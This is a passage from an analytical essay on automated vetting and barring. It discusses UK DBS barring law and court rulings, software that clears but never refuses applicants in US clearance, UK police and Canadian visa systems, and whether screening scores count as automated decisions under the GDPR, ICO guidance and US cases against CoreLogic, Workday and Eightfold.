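The right to respond before an automatic bar came from a court case. Under the original scheme, the Independent Safeguarding Authority, which made barring decisions before the DBS, barred people convicted of many of the listed offences first and let them argue only afterwards. According to *Independent Safeguarding Authority not above the rule of law* (Bracken, 2010), the scheme had affected about 72 members of the Royal College of Nursing by late 2010.

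The college and four nurses took the government to the High Court. Wagner's *Automatic for the people* describes their cases. Two had accepted police cautions for leaving their children at home unsupervised, and a third had a conviction for kissing a child without permission. The authority listed all three automatically and removed them only after many months in which they could not work as nurses. The fourth was under investigation for being drunk at work.

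The government argued that the seriousness of the offences justified barring people at once. Mr Justice Wyn Williams disagreed in November 2010. He reasoned that the scheme could hardly depend on speed when the authority had taken so long to list the nurses. People convicted of the gravest offences were usually in prison, or under supervision if they were not, so letting them make their case before they were barred would endanger almost nobody. Automatic barring did the most harm to people with minor offences, because they had the best chance of persuading the authority not to bar them.

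The judge declared the scheme incompatible with the right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. He rejected the nurses' other arguments that the authority had to offer oral hearings, that an appeal had to reconsider the whole case, and that ten years was too long to wait for a review.

Parliament changed the law, and since 10 September 2012 people have been able to make representations before the decision, according to the UK Government's *Responding to human rights judgments*. But Parliament kept the automatic bar that allows no representations. That seems defensible if the bar stays limited to offences for which no explanation could plausibly change the outcome. A legislature under pressure after the next scandal will want to add more offences, and each addition is likely to affect more people like the nurses.

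### Fixed disclosure rules in the Supreme Court

*In the matter of an application by Lorraine Gallagher for Judicial Review* (2019), usually known as P, G and W after the English claimants, was a challenge to the rules on what a certificate must disclose. The UK Supreme Court ruled on it just over eight years after the nurses' case.

P stole a sandwich and then a book worth 99p in 1999, while she was homeless and had undiagnosed schizophrenia. She had trained as a teaching assistant but could not find work. W was in a fight on the way home from school in 1982, when he was 16. Police gave G reprimands at 13 for sexual activity with two younger boys, which they thought was experimentation. Lorraine Gallagher, from Northern Ireland, was fined over seatbelts, mostly her children's. A day centre withdrew her job offer because she had not mentioned all the convictions.

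At the time, a certificate showed every conviction of anyone who had more than one. This rule applied to P, whose other conviction was for failing to answer bail on the charge of stealing the book. All four said the rules violated their right to respect for private life.

The majority held that the law may use fixed categories to decide what an employer sees, and rejected most of the attack on the categories themselves. Lady Hale thought that a workable scheme needed bright-line rules. Lord Sumption gave four reasons:

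- the employer is best placed to judge how relevant a conviction is
- there was little evidence that employers could not be objective
- the rules had to match those on what applicants themselves must reveal
- assessing every record individually would be impracticable.

Two rules still failed. The rule on multiple convictions was meant to reveal a pattern of offending, but it applied regardless of what the offences were, how similar they were and how much time separated them. The rule on disclosing reprimands given to children defeated the purpose of a reprimand, which was to correct a child without damaging their later life. P, G and Gallagher therefore won, but W lost because assault causing actual bodily harm can be serious.

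Lord Kerr dissented and would have ruled for W as well, because the scheme could produce disproportionate results on a wide scale and had no adequate safeguard against them. He suggested linking disclosure to the job in question, or letting people ask for an individual review in some cases, as Northern Ireland had done since 2016.

The government later abolished the multiple-conviction rule, so the DBS now considers each conviction separately, as NHS Employers' guidance explains. W's assault would still appear, but P's theft would not.

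Lord Sumption's first two reasons are important for automated vetting because he accepted a fixed rule about disclosure partly on the basis that an employer would use judgement afterwards. If the employer's software rejects everyone whose certificate shows a theft, a second fixed rule replaces that judgement, and nobody considers whether the applicant was homeless and stealing a sandwich. The ruling concerned the state's rules on disclosure, so it does not make automatic refusals by employers unlawful, but an employer could not fairly cite it in support of them.

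### What the DBS's AI does

On 5 November 2025, the DBS (2025) published a privacy notice for its barring work. The DBS uses AI to simplify complex processes, keep standards consistent and save time, but says "We do not use your data to make automated decisions about you". It also rules out profiling.

The Disclosure and Barring Service's business plan for 2025-26 proposed to use "assistive technology", including AI, to free staff to make barring decisions sooner. UKAuthority's *Disclosure and Barring Service outlines digital priorities* reported plans to pilot AI and use it to support operational decisions. The most specific description is of the trial mentioned earlier, in which a tool summarises referrals for barring staff.

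Public bodies can describe such tools in more detail under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff use its output. The DBS does not seem to have published a record for its barring tools. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the summariser only shortens documents or also picks out signs of risk. Picking out signs of risk would be closer to profiling, because the software would be helping to evaluate a person's behaviour.

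Even a tool that only shortens documents could affect who gets barred. Missing information counts as "no concerns" under the DBS's ratings, so an omission by the software could lead to a finding in the person's favour. A summary that repeats an allegation but leaves out the evidence against it could have the opposite effect.

The existing process partly remedies that, because the "minded to bar" letter must enclose everything the DBS relied on. If a caseworker relied on an AI summary, the person facing the bar should get it along with the original papers. That person knows what happened and has eight weeks to spot a mistake. Nobody does the same check when an omission leads the DBS to close a case, so the DBS would have to test for those errors itself, for example by having staff read a random sample of closed files in full.

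### An official or a program

An official who applies the automatic bar without representations has no more freedom to spare a deserving person than a program would. If the DBS replaced that official with software, nearly every outcome would be the same, which raises the question of what human involvement adds.

The bar is justified by who made the rule. Parliament passed the Act in public, and ministers have to name the offences in published regulations that courts can examine. An employer's table of disqualifying convictions may look the same in software, but a personnel manager or a vendor may have written it quickly, and applicants may never see it. The argument for automatic disqualification by statute therefore does not extend to every fixed rule that software can apply.

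An official still has to check the facts, because the Act requires a bar only if the DBS "is satisfied" that the person meets the criteria. The official must establish that the conviction belongs to this person, that no court has since overturned it, and that it is for the right offence. For some offences, the victim's age determines whether the person can make representations, so one wrong date of birth could deprive them of that right.

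It is unclear whether a program can be "satisfied" of anything on an official's behalf. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian appeal court held by two to one that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. English courts don't have to follow that ruling. I also think a mental process is the wrong thing to require, because an accurate check of the facts is what protects the person, and software may soon do that better than a tired official, if it doesn't already.

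A bar has a legal effect, so imposing one with no meaningful human involvement would be a significant automated decision under UK data protection law. Article 22B probably would not forbid it, because the Act requires the bar. But unless an exemption applied, Article 22C would entitle the person to make representations and get human intervention. Someone barred by software would then have a right to be heard that someone barred by an official lacks. The reviewer still could not waive the bar out of leniency, but could correct a false match.

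Giving everybody that limited right would be more sensible. Before imposing an automatic bar without representations, the DBS could allow a short period in which the person may dispute only their identity or the details of the conviction. Wyn Williams's reasoning suggests that this would reduce safety only slightly, since most people who have committed such offences are in prison or under supervision.

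### The care-home applicant and the barred lists

Theft is not a listed offence, so the applicant's conviction does not lead to an automatic bar. The DBS's barring staff could still learn of the conviction through the application for an Enhanced certificate, and they would want to know what the applicant stole and from whom.

If the applicant stole a coat from a shop, the DBS would probably close the case at the initial assessment. If they stole cash from an elderly person's handbag during a home-care visit, the theft could count as relevant conduct, because doing the same again would harm residents. The DBS would accept the conviction as fact and focus on future risk. Nine years without another offence should help the applicant, as would evidence that they stole because of a debt they have since paid off. They would have eight weeks to present this before the DBS could bar them.

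The applicant's common name is a bigger danger. Suppose someone wrongly attached a stranger's conviction for raping a child to the applicant's police record. If nobody noticed, the DBS would have to bar the applicant without hearing their side, and the applicant could be prosecuted for applying to the care home. Fingerprints would normally settle the matter, but only if somebody asked for them. Because this rule allows no exceptions, it needs better identity checks than a rule that lets applicants explain.

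The barred lists also give a reason to doubt the care home's ten-year rule. Ministers, using powers from Parliament, decided which offences should automatically keep people out of care work, and they left theft to the judgement of employers and the DBS. If the home lets software refuse everyone with a theft conviction from the past ten years, it in effect adds theft to the automatic barring offences for its own jobs. It also denies applicants the eight weeks to respond that the DBS gives to people convicted of much more serious offences.

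## The case for letting software clear people but not refuse them

Some organisations let software approve a person whose file contains nothing adverse, but send every possible refusal to a human. Insight+, the screening product described earlier, works roughly like this, as does the DBS, which finishes most Enhanced checks without asking a local police force to look at them. Governments have used the same design for security clearances, police vetting and visas.

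### Why treat approvals and refusals differently?

One argument for letting software clear people but not refuse them is that a clean file gives a reviewer very little to judge. A manager and a program will both approve a blank certificate. If the certificate shows a conviction, somebody has to decide what it means for this job, and the applicant may have an explanation. This is a better argument than the usual one, which is that a wrong refusal harms one person, who loses a job and may never learn why, while the employer can normally find somebody else. A wrong approval can also harm one person, such as a care-home resident whose savings are stolen.

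The design also leaves staff more time for doubtful cases. About 98% of US security-clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Staff who read every file with equal care would spend nearly all their time on people they were going to approve. *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* (Knouff, 2026), a memo from the federal government's personnel office, reports that 34 agencies used software for 102,100 favourable decisions in the 2025 fiscal year, which freed staff for higher-risk cases.

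Software that can clear people but not refuse them complies with Article 22 of the GDPR more easily than software that can do both, as long as a person meaningfully reviews the cases it doesn't clear. In the UK, an employer may still owe the four safeguards to people its software clears, though few of them will want to contest the decision. The UK rules for law enforcement bodies, in sections 50A to 50D, cover only adverse decisions.

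### Security clearances

The US Defense Department's software compares the applicant's questionnaire and a summary of the investigation with a list of acceptable answers. If every answer is on the list, the software grants a favourable decision. A single answer off the list, even a misremembered graduation month, sends the whole case to a human adjudicator, because the software cannot weigh one fact against another or allow for an excuse.

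In *eAdjudication*, Baweja, Morse and colleagues (2020) ran the software's rules on cases that people had already decided, then loosened the rules to see whether the software could safely clear more. They tested cases for Secret clearances and for a lower-level check that covers general suitability and access cards.

| | Secret clearance | Suitability and access cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the sample | 6,331 | 2,694 |
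| Cases the researchers counted as unfavourable | 1 | 12 |
| Cleared under the existing rules | 224 (3.5%) | 428 (15.9%) |
| Cleared under the loosest rules tested | 787 (12.4%) | 945 (35.1%) |
| Unfavourable cases cleared by mistake | 0 | 0 |

Under the existing rules, the software sent 6,107 Secret cases to people, who approved all but one. The cases came from convenience samples, so the percentages may not match normal operation. In one earlier year, the department decided 24% of its Secret applications electronically, according to DVIDS's *Reforms Improve DOD's Security Clearance Process, Official Says*.

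The zeros in the last row offer limited reassurance because almost nobody in the two samples was denied. The one unfavourable Secret case was still waiting for the applicant's reply, and eleven of the other twelve unfavourable cases were approvals that came with a warning or after a further review. That leaves one outright denial among 9,025 people, so a program that approved everybody would have got only that one wrong. Baweja and colleagues acknowledge that so few denials cannot guarantee a rule is safe, and advise weighing the risk of each change separately.

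Since then, the software has expanded and now handles more than clean cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the second quarter of 2026 says the current service, eVetting, covers cases with "no or low-risk issues". New rules for moderate-risk jobs let people who qualify start work over 20 days sooner. By the third quarter, the council counted 39 agencies using eVetting, against a target of 68. In *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*, Overbaugh (2026) told Congress that automated rules would also grant some interim Secret clearances while the full investigation continued.

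The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs these checks, is also adding AI. One of its officials described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that it then brings to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). A person still makes the final decision, but enough small decisions about what matters in a file could determine the outcome before anyone opens it.

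### Continuous vetting

The federal government used to reinvestigate people in sensitive jobs every few years. Software now checks records about them continuously and raises an alert if it finds something. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. By then, 78% of the workforce was in continuous vetting.

An alert does not take away anyone's clearance. Staff check that the alert is valid, and adjudicators weigh anything serious under the "whole person" standard in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (2017). They must consider both favourable and unfavourable information, including how serious and how recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time and any rehabilitation. A contractor's employee facing refusal also gets a written statement of reasons and can have a hearing.

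The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting* describes an early success. Staff validated an alert and told the person's security manager and the police, who made an arrest. Under the old system, the department might not have found out for another five and a half years.

People who produce no alert keep their clearance. This is also a form of automated approval, and it lasts for as long as they stay in the job.

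### The check on every police officer in the UK

In February 2023 a court sentenced David Carrick, a Metropolitan Police officer, to life in prison for rapes and other offences spanning 17 years. People had reported him to the police several times, but he kept his job. Police forces then checked their whole workforce against the Police National Database, which holds intelligence and allegations as well as convictions.

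They checked 307,452 officers, staff and volunteers, according to the NPCC's *Results published in policing's largest integrity screening project* (2024). A government statement to the UK Parliament reported that well over 99% of the checks found no new adverse information. Forces referred 461 cases to a decision-maker, about one person in every 670, and the Derbyshire Police Federation lists what happened to them:

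| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | 9 |
| Disciplinary investigation | 88 |
| Review of vetting clearance | 139 |
| Action by management | 128 |
| No further action | 97 |

If forces had automatically dismissed everyone in those 461 cases, they would have sacked 97 people whose cases needed no action and 128 whose managers could deal with the matter. But the nine criminal investigations suggest the check was worth doing.

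Human review can rule out most of the issues referred to it, as it did at Police Scotland. The Scottish Police Authority reports that the force sent 73 issues to its professional standards staff, who decided that 64 needed no action. Five members of the workforce received advice or had to declare an association, three volunteers kept their vetting after a review, and one staff member faced a criminal investigation and suspension.

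A clean result meant only that the database held nothing new. It could not clear an officer whose victims had never come forward, or whose force had failed to record their allegations. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) planned to move to continuous screening, but does not seem to have published any results by late 2026.

### Canada's visas

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) began using software in 2018 to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it extended the system to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada. An application may count as routine if, for example, Canada has approved the applicant to visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The software sorts applications that aren't routine by complexity and passes them to officers.

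Canada automates less of the decision than the American clearance system does. For a routine application, the software approves only eligibility, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. An officer still assesses admissibility, which includes criminal records and security, and makes the final decision. A person therefore always handles the part that most resembles a background check. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes similar software that the department has used to approve eligibility for some work permits.

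When it expanded the visa system, IRCC (2022) promised that the software would never refuse an application or recommend refusing one. IRCC's 2025 briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* applies the same limit to all the department's AI tools. The ban on recommendations is useful because an officer who receives a file marked "refuse" may sign it with little review.

### Waiting for a human

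People the software flags wait longer, even if a human then approves them. In one quarter of 2026, the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 continuous-vetting alerts. Reviews took 13 days on average, although 92% of the alerts were low risk. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) also reports a complaint from the defence contractor MANTECH that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions. At DCSA, alerts that needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

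Applicants from immigrant families were more likely to face this delay. One rule in the Secret test accepted only relatives with US citizenship, and it flagged 1,114 of the 6,331 cases, most often because a relative was a citizen of Mexico or the Philippines. Human reviewers eventually approved nearly all of these applicants. None of the changes that Baweja and colleagues tested relaxed the citizenship rule.

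Defenders can point out that a relative abroad may matter to national security, because a foreign government could pressure that relative. They can also argue that flagged applicants lose nothing, since without the software everyone would wait for a human reviewer. The second argument holds if each applicant has a job reserved, but not if the job goes to whoever is ready first, because clearing one candidate in seconds then puts the flagged one at a new disadvantage.

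An organisation can reduce this harm by comparing how often it flags different groups and removing flags that almost never lead to a refusal. Some of these flags are plain mistakes, as when the Defense Department's rules flagged men under 18 for not having registered for military conscription, which the law does not require until they turn 18. A deadline for human review would help with the remaining flags if the employer holds the job open until then.

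### What the reviewer makes of a flag

A reviewer who sees only flagged cases may take the flag as evidence that something is wrong. In the Secret sample, however, flagged cases were barely more likely to be unfavourable than cases overall (one in 6,107 compared with one in 6,331). Experiments on reviewers suggest that some who didn't know these figures would still start out suspicious.

The adjudicators in that sample approved nearly everyone, so they were evidently more at risk of carelessness than of excessive suspicion. After hundreds of false alarms, a reviewer can stop reading carefully and approve the one case that should have been refused.

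Sending refusals to a person does not guarantee that they will be correct. The Information Security Oversight Office reports that Defense Department lawyers, acting as a second check on proposed refusals, reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons over a year and rejected 90 of them, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate.

One remedy is to hide the reason for the referral until the reviewer has read the file and recorded a view. This takes longer, because the reason also shows the reviewer where to look. An organisation can't hide a conviction from the reviewer who has to assess it, but it can at least show the conviction without a red label or a risk rating.

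A reviewer who knows that clean cases never reach them could infer that a case is unusual, even if the reason for its referral is hidden. A Canadian officer, for example, could infer this from seeing that the software has not approved an application's eligibility, even without a recommendation. Mixing some clean files into the queue would weaken that inference and also provide a check on the software's approvals.

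### The people nobody looks at again

People whom the software wrongly refers will usually complain if the delay goes on long enough, but nobody complains about being wrongly cleared. An organisation therefore sees the effects of its false alarms every day, in salaries and delays, but may learn of a wrong clearance only after someone gets hurt. This puts steady pressure on it to loosen the rules. Knouff tells agencies that any decision not to use automated clearance should be based on data, but sets no similar test for agencies that do use it.

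Agencies can use random audits to estimate how often software wrongly clears people, but the audits have to be large. If staff re-examine 300 cleared cases and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all clearances are wrong. But 1% of the 102,100 favourable decisions that agencies automated in 2025 would be about 1,000 people. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or about 100 people, staff would need to check some 3,000 cases without finding a mistake. That is less than 3% of the files, so an agency that saves so much labour through automation can spare the staff time.

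The auditors must also look beyond the original file, because a person reading it cannot detect a record the search missed any more than the software could. In a useful audit, they would search again with corrected personal details or telephone a former employer. Continuous vetting adds some protection by catching later offences, but it relies on the same databases.

Because of these mistakes, an automated clearance should settle only that the search found nothing adverse, and a manager should judge whether the person is suitable. The mistakes don't justify having people read every blank certificate, since a tired reader would miss them too.

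### The care-home applicant under a one-way system

Suppose the care home's software can clear anyone whose certificate is blank but cannot reject anyone, and all other applicants go to the manager. The applicant's certificate shows a theft, so the manager reads the file and can ask what happened nine years ago before the home makes a decision.

The applicant is better off than in the earlier English example, where they had to ask for a human review after the refusal. But the software could clear a rival with a blank certificate the same afternoon. If the manager is away until Monday and the home needs a carer this weekend, the rival gets the job even though nobody has refused the applicant. The home can prevent this by choosing a candidate before it runs the check, and keeping the job open for a few days while the manager reviews the result.

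A close match with a stranger's record can cause the same delay for someone with no convictions at all.

The rival may be the greater risk to residents. If they spent five years working abroad and stole from a patient there, their certificate would probably be blank, because the DBS cannot access overseas criminal records. The software would clear them, and so would a manager who read only the certificate, so the home should still have someone call the rival's last employer before the first shift.

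## Is a score, a match or a fixed rule already a decision?

A screening firm that marks an applicant "review" has not formally refused anyone. When a German woman asked the credit agency SCHUFA about a loan she had failed to get, the agency replied that it only sent information to its partners, who made the decisions. After a CoreLogic check, a Connecticut property manager's rejection letter stated that CoreLogic had not made the decision. Workday, whose software screens job applications, said in June 2026 that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026).

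If these firms are right, limits on automated decisions do not apply to them. The limits may not apply to their clients either, because a client can point to the employee who signed the refusal.

The firms have a case that supplying information is not itself a decision. A court clerk who supplies a copy of a conviction has not decided whether anyone gets a job, however much the employer relies on it. If all influential information counted as a decision, every DBS certificate would be one. But it is hard to say how much of the decision the client must still make.

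### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay a loan by comparing them with others who share their characteristics. The woman, known in the case as OQ, asked to see her data and to have some entries erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The data protection commissioner for Hesse declined to intervene, so she went to a Wiesbaden court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

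In December 2023, the CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Michalsons, a South African law firm, explains that SCHUFA, which produced the score, therefore needed one of Article 22's exceptions, and that the case went back to Wiesbaden to settle whether German law provided one.

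The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The bank might have to explain the refusal but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment does not make clear how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the Court took its account of the lenders' behaviour from the referring court. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether a score that led to refusal in 70% of cases would count. It also described the score as playing a "determining role", which seems stricter than "draws strongly". For example, a bad reference can weigh strongly against an applicant without determining the result.

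Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA judgment to software that grouped jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work. The public employment service argued that its advisers had the final say. The court held that this was not enough to settle the case, and sent it back for findings on how far the software's result determined what the advisers did. The employment service did not pass the score to another organisation, so the reasoning in SCHUFA is not limited to firms that sell scores to others.

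The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment in 2025 dealt with the kind of explanation OQ had been unable to get. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

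### When "review" means "no"

Suppose a European screening firm marks 100 of a care home's applicants "review", and the home rejects 97 of them after reading only the label and without asking for an explanation. The label is then in effect a refusal, and under SCHUFA the firm has probably made an automated decision. If the home instead telephones all 100 and hires 60, the label has led to an actual review.

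The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the software's flag decided the outcome. A careful manager might also reject 97 out of 100 flagged applicants if the software flagged only recent convictions for serious violence. The Defense Department's reviewers approved almost every flagged Secret case, so the flag did not determine the result there. In a doubtful case, a court would need to know what the reviewers read, what they asked the applicants and whether they could have approved them.

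The same label from the same software may therefore be a decision for one client but not for another. Screening firms cannot see what happens in each client's office, but they could require clients to report how many flagged people they hire, and investigate those that hire almost none. The firms already have a commercial reason to know whether their flags are useful.

It also matters who chose the criteria. SCHUFA had designed its own score. If the care home wrote a table of disqualifying convictions and the firm only ran it, the home can explain the result and the gap is much smaller. Under the GDPR, the firm would normally be a "processor" for that step, handling data on the home's instructions, and the decision would be the home's.

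The gap reappears wherever the firm relies on its own methods. If its software classifies a shoplifting conviction as robbery, the home sees only "robbery" and cannot explain the mistake. The home cannot explain a false match either. Software that treats Paul Lucas and Paul Lukas as one person has reached a conclusion from their names, dates of birth and addresses. If the home turns down almost everyone with a record, the applicant is rejected because of that conclusion.

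A match is hard to distinguish from the prediction in SCHUFA when the software estimates the probability that two records belong to the same person and reports a match above some threshold. A firm could still argue that a match is only a statement of fact, but a wrong match does as much damage as a wrong prediction. A better argument is that a match leaves the client more to decide than a credit score does, because the client still has to judge what the conviction means. That argument fails if the client has automated that judgment too.

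### A rule that somebody wrote in advance

In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO defines "decision" broadly, covering a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what an organisation does or engage a person's rights. But it excludes a system that only applies a simple rule a human has already set. For example, when a machine rejects a type of payment card that a business has already decided not to take, the ICO treats the decision as the business's.

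In the same draft, the ICO says that designing or building a system does not count as meaningful human involvement in its decisions. The ICO reasons that design happens long before the system deals with any real person, so the designer cannot influence a specific outcome.

Both statements are sensible on their own, but they conflict when applied to the care home's ten-year table for theft convictions. Under the ICO's statement about rules, the manager who wrote the table made the decision, so the home owes the applicant none of the UK safeguards. But the manager wrote the table before the applicant applied, and never considered the applicant's references or the nine years since the theft. The ICO's reason for disregarding designers also applies to this manager.

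The ICO could reply that the statements concern separate questions. An organisation first asks whether the system makes a decision, and considers human involvement only if it does. This reading makes the draft formally consistent, but it does not explain why writing a rule should count as deciding a person's case when designing a system does not.

Suppose the home replaces its rule with a points table. A theft conviction scores four. The home adds three points if the theft was in the past five years and two if the job gives access to residents' rooms. It subtracts three for a good reference from another care employer. It refuses anyone with five points or more. Our applicant, whose theft was nine years ago, would score six without the reference and three with it.

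The points table looks much more like the "evaluation or analysis of personal information" that the ICO says a decision needs. It resembles the draft's example of a lettings platform that combines a person's letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour to decide whether they may rent. The table would therefore probably trigger the safeguards.

But the table has only three yes-or-no questions about someone with a theft conviction, so there are eight possible combinations of answers. The home could list all eight with "accept" or "refuse" beside each, and every line would be as fixed as the ten-year rule. The software would give each applicant the same result as before. Whether it made a decision would then depend on how someone had set out the policy.

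The distinction also wrongly favours employers that consider less about each applicant. A home that ignores references and how recent an offence is within the ten years can refuse people without any safeguards, while one that takes more account of the individual must explain its decision and offer a human review.

Organisations apply fixed rules constantly, and it would be absurd to require a human review every time a machine declined a card payment. The ICO does not need to exclude fixed rules to prevent this, because the UK safeguards already apply only to significant decisions, such as refusing someone a job, and declining a payment usually isn't one.

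Other parts of the draft fit badly with this exclusion. The ICO lists tax liabilities and fines among decisions with a legal effect, although many of these follow from fixed rules. It also describes a clocking-in system that flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. An HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, and the ICO treats this review as meaningful human involvement. If applying a preset limit were never a decision by the system, the employer could have sent the warning automatically without triggering the safeguards.

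The legislation does not mention preset rules. The test in Article 22A is whether there was meaningful human involvement in taking the decision. In ordinary English, refusing this applicant is a decision, and nobody was involved in taking it. A court could therefore reject the ICO's exclusion, or the ICO could revise it before finalising the guidance, so an employer that relied on the draft would be taking a risk. In the EU, Article 22 probably covers the ten-year table anyway.

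A narrower exclusion would be easier to defend. A rule could count as the rule-maker's decision if a human reviewer could not depart from it, as with the most serious statutory bars. Even then, somebody should be able to check that the conviction belongs to the applicant. A payment terminal can read the type of card directly, but a vetting program often has to work out whose record it has found, which involves analysis even if applying the rule does not.

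### Who answers for the output in American courts?

American courts have handled the same dispute under older laws on discrimination and consumer reports. These laws apply whether or not a decision was automated, so the cases are mainly about whether the software supplier can be liable for what happened to the applicant.

#### Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic

Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after a 2015 accident left him with a traumatic brain injury. In April 2016 she asked to move to a larger flat in her building, and the property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE. The report read "Record(s) Found", and the on-site manager told her his application had been denied. She learned only in December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge had been withdrawn by April 2017, and he was allowed to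 move in that June, 14 months after the refusal.

Landlords using CrimSAFE choose which offences matter and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions. WinnResidential also chose to hide the full report from on-site staff because it worried that leasing commissions would influence them. The report included an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records", but the leasing agent could not see the records. WinnResidential later said it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

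Arroyo argued that CoreLogic had violated the Fair Housing Act because refusals based on criminal records disproportionately affect Hispanic applicants. In Cohen Milstein's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, her lawyers say screening companies "functionally make rental decisions" for landlords. The Biden administration supported her appeal in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*.

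She lost in February 2026, when the Second Circuit decided *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*. The court agreed with her that a company can be liable under the Act without being the landlord, but it required her to prove that CoreLogic directly caused the refusal, not just that the refusal was foreseeable. WinnResidential had chosen the criteria, decided who saw the full report and made the final decision. The court found that the refusal depended too much on the landlord's own discretion for CoreLogic's product to have directly caused it.

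Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which someone who feeds biased information to a decision-maker can be responsible for the result. The Second Circuit held that the theory did not apply because WinnResidential was applying its own policy, not CoreLogic's.

This is a reasonable answer to who wrote the rule, but a less satisfying one to who considered the case, since the leasing agent had only a label and WinnResidential said it did not know the details. The CJEU feared much the same gap. Arroyo could still pursue the landlord, and reached a settlement with it. But the ruling gives screening firms a reason to leave every setting to the client and print a reminder to verify the result, which does not help an applicant if the person reading it cannot see the file.

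#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success, and that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday was liable as an agent of the employers using its tools. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) concludes from the rulings so far that a tool that scores, ranks or filters applicants may expose its vendor to liability, while one that applies an employer's own knockout criteria is safer. CrimSAFE resembles the second kind of tool, which helps reconcile the two cases, although they also involve different laws.

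Lin allowed age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action in May 2025. In June 2026 she mostly rejected Workday's latest attempt to end the case, in which it argued that its liability under California law must depend on its customers' liability. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that she held a vendor directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities. The claims can cover jobs outside the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

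None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated. CoreLogic won after a ten-day trial, on evidence about what its product did and what the landlord controlled. Lin has mainly decided that Mobley and the other plaintiffs may try to prove their allegations, and the parties were still exchanging evidence in the autumn. Workday may still show that employers controlled the results as fully as WinnResidential did.

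#### Kistler v. Eightfold

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, the two applicants suing Eightfold, argue that its zero-to-five score is a consumer report under the FCRA, the federal law on background reports. If they are right, Eightfold owed them duties similar to those of an ordinary background-check firm, and employers should have shown them the report before using it to reject them. They do not need to prove discrimination or show that Eightfold decided anything.

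Lee's *AI Hiring Under Fire* describes allegations against Eightfold that low-ranked candidates were discarded before any human saw their applications. Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or customers provide. The company argues that its score is not a consumer report and that it is not a consumer reporting agency.

The usual defence, that a firm only supplies information, is weak here because the FCRA regulates supplying information about people to employers. Eightfold therefore has to argue about the kind of information and where it came from. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests that the plaintiffs' case gets stronger as a tool moves from organising facts, such as job titles, to making inferences about a person. On that view, a rating of "culture" fit might be a report even if a list of past employers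 is not.

TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs are stretching a decades-old law and that legislators should settle the matter. Congress did not have hiring models in mind in 1970, but it wrote the FCRA to cover firms that evaluate people as well as firms that collect facts, so applying it to a new method of evaluation is not obviously a stretch. The stronger objection depends on where the data comes from. If Eightfold only compared a CV with a job description on behalf of the employer who received the CV, it would look more like an office software company than a credit bureau.

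The case has moved from state to federal court. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green published its review, around September. The CFPB issued guidance in 2024 that the FCRA covers algorithmic scores of this kind but withdrew it in 2025, so the judge has to interpret the statute without it.

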